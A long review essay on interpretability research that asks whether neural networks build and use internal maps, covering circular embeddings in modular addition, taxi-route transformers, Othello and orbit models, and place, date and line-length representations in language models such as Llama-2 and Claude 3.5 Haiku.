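They also removed everything from the embeddings except one circle. The network with constant attention then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary transformer's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

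With one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula would explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variation even in the scores of a perfect pizza, so an analyst who tried only that formula could easily have accepted it on the strength of a 75% fit.

The constant-attention network had six circles. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three reached only 16.7% on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the weaker three helped early in training and then fell out of use. These circles are still visible in the embeddings, and their shape doesn't show that the network hardly uses them.

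A network can also solve the task without circular embeddings. By the team's strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had them, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisting curve.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the clock and the pizza as two versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so each circle instead narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and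 several circles together leave only one candidate. The number of circles the networks used grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as this account predicts.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. These inputs should form a circle if attention has already added the angles, as in the clock algorithm, and a disc if it has only averaged the embeddings. They found a disc in two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one supposedly a clock and the other supposedly a pizza. Two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation in each. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were again almost indistinguishable.

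The team concludes that the clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally. Their theorem assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, which excludes the products that the clock requires. The conclusion therefore depends on the measurements. The shared disc alone doesn't explain why the two designs scored so differently in Zhong and colleagues' tests. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still lists the clock and the pizza as different solutions, alongside the account that unifies them.

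How many algorithms there are depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. But researchers have disagreed for more than two years about what a one-layer network does on a task they fully understand. They all accept that its embeddings form circles, so the circles can't show which account of the network is right.

### A circle that the sum does not use

The modular addition networks use at least some of their circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that the language model Llama-3.1-8B also represents the months as a circle, but doesn't use it for the main calculation when answering questions about months. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway around the circle.

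The team searched for the part of the internal vector that determines the answer, and copied it from a question about months into an ordinary sum. When they copied it from the August question, the network's answer to the sum became 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such questions, the predicted number appeared in over 60% of cases, and the network never answered with a month. Questions whose sums were 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums lead to September and are the same point on a circle of twelve months.

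The network combines the two inputs in layer 18, but probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the resulting month at the same position in the sequence until layers 22 to 25. The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, which also handle hours, weekdays and plain numbers. Disabling them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons work with circles, but instead of the 12-month period, they use periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers.

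The first premise therefore fails for the month circle, at least for the addition. The circle might still help convert August into 8, or 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the network turns the sum into a month.

### A good map behind bad routes

The opposite error is to conclude from a network's behaviour that it has no map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. The networks received the origin, the destination and the turns so far, such as N or SW, and predicted the next turn. Some trained on shortest paths, some on noisy shortest paths, and some on random walks.

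The random-walk network chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan. The network also did much worse when they forced it away from its destination on three quarters of its moves. They concluded that the map it had learned was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, computed the same random-walk network's average internal vector for each of about 4,500 intersections. They could then identify the taxi's current intersection in new rides by finding the average closest to the network's current vector. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections that appeared in those rides.

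They then "teleported" the taxi from an intersection next to its goal to another intersection, from which a different turn leads to the goal, by subtracting the first intersection's vector and adding the second's. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new location. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

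The routes looked so bad because the network's vectors for different intersections overlap. It packs thousands of intersections into a small space, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, another intersection's vector can dominate and make an illegal turn seem legal. This happens mostly on long rides, when the goal is still far away. The test routes had a median length of 32 moves, while training routes started 9 moves from their goal. Situations at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the goal made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test.

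Another of the original tests takes two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same goal, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs. The network failed on 94 of them, even though its vectors identified the correct intersection for both routes in every pair. The trouble arose later, in the continuations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* had already changed the choice of test routes in 2025, so that difficulties with planning far ahead would not look like errors in the map. (That paper also found that deeper networks did much better on the taxi task.)

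When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's vector after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The share of successful detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so weak tracking of the current position doesn't explain all the failures. Their description of the map as "highly faithful" is also somewhat overstated, because when they gave the network an intersection and a turn, the correct next intersection's vector grew more than any other intersection's for only 76.6% of streets.

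The original conclusion fits the other two networks much better. By the same 90% accuracy criterion, only 12.7% of intersections were identifiable in the network trained on shortest paths, and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Both almost never completed a detour. Bad routes can therefore come from a bad map or from poor use of a good one, and the networks' behaviour alone didn't reveal which was the cause.

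### Can the network reuse its map?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead retrained each network on a small dataset for a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that has learned the true state of the domain should more easily learn new tasks that depend on that state.

Their main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. The researchers then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

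They also retrained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one group of systems, the program instead found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It found a different formula for each of five groups, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

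That comparison may be unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a list of positions contains very little information about it. The transformer had to infer the mass, while the comparison model received it directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distance could be calculated from the positions and should have appeared in every formula.

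*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause in the transformer's design. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, much like the labels in the grid puzzles. A linear probe recovered the true positions poorly from the learned embeddings, so accurate prediction was not enough to produce a good map of space. Transformers did learn Newtonian mechanics when they had general assumptions built in, such as smoothness in space and a focus on recent observations.

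Vafa and colleagues also retrained Othello networks on random yes-or-no labels for boards. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and often different answers for games that reach different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had improved neither score. Recurrent networks improved on the first measure but not the second.

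This is consistent with the accurate probes for the Othello board. A network's vectors may contain the board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and the network can use any of it when retrained. Probes can therefore recover the board accurately even if the test shows that the network uses other information more readily for a new task.

### Local rules in Othello

One explanation for these results is that Othello networks rely on many small rules. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that describes the network's calculations as "bags of heuristics". One such rule might be that if a player moves to C4 when the opponent holds D4 and the player holds E4, D4 changes colour. This rule covers only three squares, so the network would need others like it for every part of the board and every direction. Other researchers have found rule-based neurons in Othello-GPT, which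 is consistent with this explanation.

However, local rules could just as easily produce a record of the board as replace one. The rule about C4 updates the state of D4, and a later layer can then use that state to find legal moves. The patching experiments on Othello support this reading, because changing the record changed the predicted moves to match. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) repeated such edits and also reported nearly perfect results. Patching tests how the network uses the record, while the evidence for local rules mainly concerns how the record arises.

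The architecture is another reason to expect local rules. An eight-layer transformer can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time, since it has only eight steps to process all the moves. Applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best it can do. The network's errors could show how far these rules generalise. If it learned separate rules for each part of the board, its errors should be concentrated on rare patterns, such as captures of five or six discs along an edge. If it learned something more general, it should handle these about as well as common patterns of similar difficulty.

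Vafa and colleagues propose, more specifically, that networks group together boards with the same legal moves. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns, and 91% of the vectors were most similar to the average of their own group. Yet the network could tell the individual intersections apart. The grouping made the network more robust, since confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if they allow the same turns.

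A study of a chess network provides evidence that a game-playing network can do more than apply rules to the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network, Leela, represents good future moves, and that in some positions these representations are crucial to its choice of move.

### Which interventions would settle it?

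Interventions provide the best evidence for all three premises, but they have to target the arrangement. Suppose that, in the earlier translation puzzle, a researcher replaces C's vector with its right-hand neighbour's, and the predicted D also moves one column to the right. This shows that the network uses C's vector, but the same would happen even if the 400 positions had arbitrary codes.

The teleportation test swaps the vector of one intersection for that of another, so it shows that the network uses the identity of the intersection, but not whether it uses the layout of the city. A linear probe recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections it was not trained on with an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.534 in an untrained network. But Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the network uses this layout.

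A better test would shift C's vector by a one-column step estimated from other positions. Because the sheet is curved, the step changes direction across the board, so the estimate would have to come from nearby rows.

Another test would remove from training every translation that involves one corner of the board but keep the other rules there, so that the corner's embeddings still receive training. If the network then solved translations in the corner, it must have learned a rule that applies across the map. If it failed, it may have learned translations region by region. In a stricter version, researchers would leave one position out of training entirely, then give it a vector inferred from its neighbours' vectors. Correct answers would show that the network can handle a position it never trained on, given only its place on the map.

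Removing part of the geometry is informative if it causes a specific kind of error. Beckmann and colleagues found directions in the taxi network that encode the bearing of the goal. With those directions removed, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Two of the addition neurons in Llama distinguish odd from even sums. When Feucht and colleagues disabled them, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring ones of the wrong parity. In the grid puzzles, removing the directions that encode the column should produce answers in the right row but the wrong column.

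The table gives the expected results for three cases: the network calculates with the map, it uses the vectors as arbitrary codes, or the map is a by-product that later steps don't use.

| Intervention on the grid network | Calculates with the map | Arbitrary codes | Unused by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace C's whole vector with its neighbour's | D moves one column | D moves one column | D moves one column |
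| Add a one-column step estimated from other positions | D moves one column | Unpredictable answer | D stays where it was |
| Give an unseen position the vector its neighbours imply | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |
| Remove the directions that encode the column | Right rows, wrong columns | Errors in rows and columns alike | No loss |

Real results would be less clear-cut. Removing a map may not hurt performance because the network has a second copy of the information. A large edit can also produce a vector unlike any that occurs in normal use, so researchers need control edits of the same size. The patching in the Sudoku study had no such controls. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the circular features tenfold to steer the answers, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully determine the output. Editing only the coordinates would be even harder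 in the recurrent grid walkers, which have no separate stage that contains little else.

### When nobody knows the domain

In all these cases, the researchers knew the domain, such as where the taxi was or which month follows August, so they could check their interpretation against it. For a network trained on protein sequences or financial data, the analyst may have nothing to check against and has to guess which units the network uses. Even a natural guess can mislead, as it did with the probes for individual Sudoku cells.

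Modular multiplication is a simple mathematical example. Modulo 7, the products of the numbers 1 to 6 have no obvious circular pattern if the numbers are in their usual order. But each of them is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, called discrete logarithms, with wrap-around after 5. For instance, 2 × 6 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. If the numbers are arranged by exponent, in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, multiplying them is the same as adding on a six-hour clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* recounts that earlier researchers found no clear structure in networks trained on modular multiplication, unlike those trained on addition. They had analysed the numbers in their usual order.

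An analyst can miss a geometry by looking for the wrong one, or can find the expected geometry and stop too soon, as the month circle in Llama shows. Feucht and colleagues avoided this by first using interventions to locate the part of the vector that determines the answer, and then examining its shape. They still had to guess the intermediate steps, but an incorrect guess would have made the interventions fail, whereas a picture of the embeddings would not have revealed the error.

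### Understanding or compressed statistics?

Some researchers see learned maps as evidence that networks grasp the structure of a task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this "geometry as algorithm" and argues that the circles in modular addition show that networks turn algebraic structure into geometry instead of memorising isolated labels. Beckmann and colleagues draw on a philosophical account in which representing a world requires that a system's internal structure match the external one and that the system use the match.

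On the other view, a map is a compact summary of the training data. Feucht and colleagues describe recent theories in which such shapes are "an artifact of data statistics" and note that researchers have rarely tested what role the shapes play in a network's behaviour.

The two views predict the same performance on typical inputs, because the rules of a domain also shape its statistics. Their predictions differ for inputs that the rules allow but that are rare or absent in the training data. If a network has only summarised its data, its answers should get worse as inputs become less typical. If it applies the rules to a map, unusual inputs should be no harder than others of the same complexity. The predictions also differ for new kinds of question, because a network that can track the state of the domain should need only a few examples to learn to answer them.

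Othello-GPT did well on unusual inputs. Its predictions stayed accurate after researchers edited its record of the board to show positions that legal play can't reach. The taxi network did less well, with errors clustered in situations that were rare in training, although the streets were the same. The evidence from new tasks favours compressed statistics. Earlier training did not help Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer learn new functions of the board, and their orbit network did not find a consistent law of gravity. A network can therefore use a map well for the task it was trained on but fail to apply it to a different one.

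## Do large language models form such maps from text?

Large language models learn to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, which include atlases, timetables and history books. Researchers can't rewrite all this text so that nearby cities no longer appear together and then retrain the model, so they mostly can't run the controls that could show where a small network's map came from. They can still look for maps in these models and edit any they find, or invent a new layout and show it to the model in the prompt.

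### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They also trained probes for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of date. The table shows the R² on names the probes were not trained on.

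| What the probes predict | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

A probe can score well at locating places around the world even if the model has no map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might instead have one direction for each country, with the directions unrelated to each other. The probe could then learn each country's location from its own training labels and place every town at the centre of its country.

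To test this, they withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. For each place, they calculated the percentage of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 50%. In the largest model, the percentage was 7.1% for ordinary test places and 16.4% for places in withheld countries. The probe tended to put a withheld country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The vectors therefore seem to encode more than a list of countries, though a model that also recorded continents could produce some of this result. For New York, withholding a borough raised the percentage from 26.2% to 43.3%, so there is little evidence of a city map. Withholding a century of historical figures affected date predictions much less, raising the percentage only from 11.5% to 11.9%.

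Gurnee and Tegmark present their results as evidence against the view that language models learn only superficial statistics, but the statistics of text contain geographic information. Earlier researchers had recovered rough positions of cities from how often their names occur together, and one study did this for Middle-earth using *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that this work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their map is larger and more accurate, but it could still come from the same kind of word statistics.

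They also tested whether the model uses the information. One neuron in the smallest model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Fixing its activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. In another test, they gave the model a passage that stopped just before naming the region where Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes. Disabling a neuron that responds to location made "Europe" about seven times less likely as the next word.

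These tests are limited. For the disabled neurons, the paper lists only the ten passages where predictions worsened most. Disabling the date neuron mostly affected words in song and album titles, so the neuron isn't only about dates. A neuron that shifts a predicted decade is evidence that the model uses the date, but not that it uses distances or directions on a map.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examined the smallest Llama-2 model using the same data. Its probe looks for several smooth functions of the date that can be read linearly from the vectors, instead of only the date itself. The release dates of 29,503 works lay along a curve rather than a straight line.

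### A circle of months from word counts

Karkada and colleagues describe word embeddings as the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix M. This account can explain both the curve and the success of linear probes. Their main assumption is that the entry of M for two months depends only on the gap between them, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, and it holds approximately in Wikipedia.

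Suppose that the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. Put the months 30 degrees apart on a circle, and give the month at angle θ the value cos θ. Multiplying this list of values by M replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve. Two months that are equally far before and after it have the same weight, and their values add up to

cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ) = 2 cos φ cos θ,

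where φ is the gap. Each such pair contributes a multiple of the month's own value, and the multiple is the same for every month. The wave therefore keeps its shape, which makes it an eigenvector. The same is true of the sine wave and of waves that repeat several times a year.

With these weights, the two waves that repeat once a year account for 44% of the variation among the months, and the two that repeat twice a year account for 22%. Faster waves account for less. The first two principal components therefore place the months on a circle, each at (cos θ, sin θ). The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

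Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. For places, the leading patterns are long waves across the map. Karkada and colleagues calculated these patterns for the 48 contiguous US states by assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance. They found similar patterns in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in two Google models, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B. They had to set aside the first component in Gemma 2 2B, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

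A linear probe can recover the year from such a curve by adding waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, and more waves give a better approximation. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores are therefore compatible with a strongly curved arrangement and don't imply that the model has a single direction for time.

The theory also explains why the circle survived when Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence for it by setting the matrix entries for all pairs of months to zero. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, their dot products could reproduce the altered matrix, including the zeros, and the circle would be lost. With fewer dimensions, the embeddings keep only the largest patterns, such as the seasonal one in words like "ski" and "beach". Pairs of months account for only 144 of the 625 million entries in a matrix for 25,000 words, so zeroing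 them barely changes that pattern.

In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the dot products between months even came close to the deleted values. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

A circle of months in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons about the calendar, since word counts alone can produce one. The proofs cover only word-embedding models, but the vectors in larger models look as the theory predicts. Karkada and colleagues note that the theory leaves out how language models adapt to context. In Wikipedia embeddings, for example, the other meaning of "may" shifts May from its expected place in the circle, but Gemma can use the prompt to identify the word as a month.

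### Grids that exist only in the prompt

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this ability to adapt. They randomly assigned unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the points of a square grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk on the grid, written as a list of words, each a grid neighbour of the one before.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and its training text can't contain the layout because the researchers had only just invented it. A grid in the model's vectors must therefore come from how the trained network processes the prompt. In the grid puzzles of Mojžíšek and colleagues, the map instead formed as the weights changed over many epochs.

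Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors across its occurrences in the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages with PCA. When the walk was long enough, the averages from the later layers formed a recognisable grid. The first two components had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with the two smoothest patterns on the grid, which a spectral bias would favour. Vectors of neighbouring words moved closest together shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

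In another test, they put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The model learned to follow the new order in its predictions, but the first two components, which capture the most prominent geometry, still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth components.

To test whether the model uses the grid, they replaced the first two or three components of the last word's vector with those of a different word. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position.

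| Change | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% |

The components clearly affect the predictions, although Park and colleagues call the test preliminary. But each word has its own pair of coordinates, so the model might use the coordinates only to identify the word and not use the distances between words.

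### Copying as an alternative explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the task doesn't require a map. An induction circuit is a group of attention heads that finds earlier occurrences of the current word and copies what came next. In a random walk, that next word is always a valid neighbour. The paper reports that disabling these heads substantially degrades the model's performance.

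The grid could then be a side effect. Some heads add information about the previous word to each word's vector, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaging over many occurrences therefore mixes each word's vector with those of all its neighbours. In the critique, applying one round of such mixing to random vectors produced the same kind of grid under PCA.

A rough calculation shows why one round of averaging is enough. On a 4 by 4 grid of random vectors, the two smoothest patterns together account for 2/15, or 13%, of the variation. Replacing each vector with the midpoint between itself and the average of its neighbours raises the patterns' share to about 37% and makes them the two leading components.

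Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because the model's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, unlike the curve they calculated for copying. But their calculation assumed that copying works perfectly after a word has appeared once or twice, and real attention heads may need more examples. Their editing experiment doesn't rule out copying either, since changing a word's leading components could also change which earlier words the induction heads match.

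In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B a task it couldn't solve by copying word pairs from earlier in the text. They assigned four words to each point of a hidden 4 by 4 lattice. At each step of a random walk on the lattice, the model received one of the current point's four words at random. Certain pairs of words never followed each other, although other words from the same two points did. After walks of up to 2,048 tokens, when the model reached one word of a withheld pair, it scored the other word higher than words from points that weren't neighbours, though by a somewhat smaller margin than for pairs it had seen.

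The model must have generalised in some way, but not necessarily by forming a two-dimensional map. The four words at each point had related meanings, such as four animals or four foods. If animal words often come before food words in the prompt, a model can raise the scores of all food words after any animal word, which requires only a list of which categories are next to each other. Repeating the experiment with four unrelated words at each point would remove that shortcut.

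Hosseini and colleagues measured how sharply the path through the vectors turns from one word to the next. The path became straighter as the prompt grew, including for the withheld transitions. They didn't measure whether the vectors formed a lattice either, and they didn't test whether the straightening affects the predictions.

Even if a model has formed a grid, it may have trouble using it for another purpose. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't apply such representations flexibly. In one condition of its tests, an instruction comes between the walk and the prediction. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked examples in the prompt help models name a word two steps away on the grid. The researchers left out questions whose answer appeared exactly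 two positions from the starting word in the walk, so the model couldn't copy it from there.

### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed evidence that a language model computes with a learned geometry concerns a much simpler quantity, the number of characters in a line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one example, lines can have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop. The word doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to work out the number of characters.

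A linear probe after an early layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a straight line, where 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range, and a separate perpendicular direction for each count, which would take 150 dimensions.

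They tested the curve in two ways:

- They removed its leading directions from one early layer. Compared with removing the same number of random directions, this had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.
- In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

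The second test, which resembles teleporting the taxi in the Manhattan network, shows that the model uses the count, but arbitrary codes for the 150 counts could give the same result. The model's attention weights are better evidence that the arrangement of the codes matters. The model has a second curve for the width of the previous line, and some attention heads rotate the two curves relative to each other. After this rotation, each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1, compared with at most about 0.25 before. The heads therefore respond when the line is almost full, whatever its width.

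A linear map on six dimensions is determined by what it does to six independent vectors, so it couldn't line up 150 arbitrary codes with 150 others at a nearly constant offset. This step must therefore depend on how the counts are arranged. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear boundary can largely separate words that fit from words that don't.

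Gurnee and colleagues first looked for this mechanism with probes, but they trained them for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of the token's position and the line width. They made progress after using a method that breaks the vectors into features without labels. This revealed ten features for different ranges of the count.

### Which models researchers have tested

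| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark, places and dates | Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters; Pythia with 160 million to 6.9 billion |
| Karkada and colleagues, months, years and states | Wikipedia word embeddings; EmbeddingGemma; Gemma 2 2B |
| Park and colleagues, grids in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B; Llama-3.2-1B; Gemma-2-2B and 9B |
| Hosseini and colleagues, hidden lattice | Gemma-2-27B |
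| Gurnee and colleagues, line length | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

All the language models in the table except EmbeddingGemma came out in 2023 or 2024. There don't seem to be comparable studies of the leading models of 2026, and outside researchers can't examine the internal vectors of most of them. Larger models had more accurate maps of places and dates in Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, but extrapolating from this to other maps would be risky. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break task on several open models and found that size alone didn't determine how well they did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested more models on the word-grid task, but it measured only how much probability they assign to valid next words, not whether their vectors form a grid.
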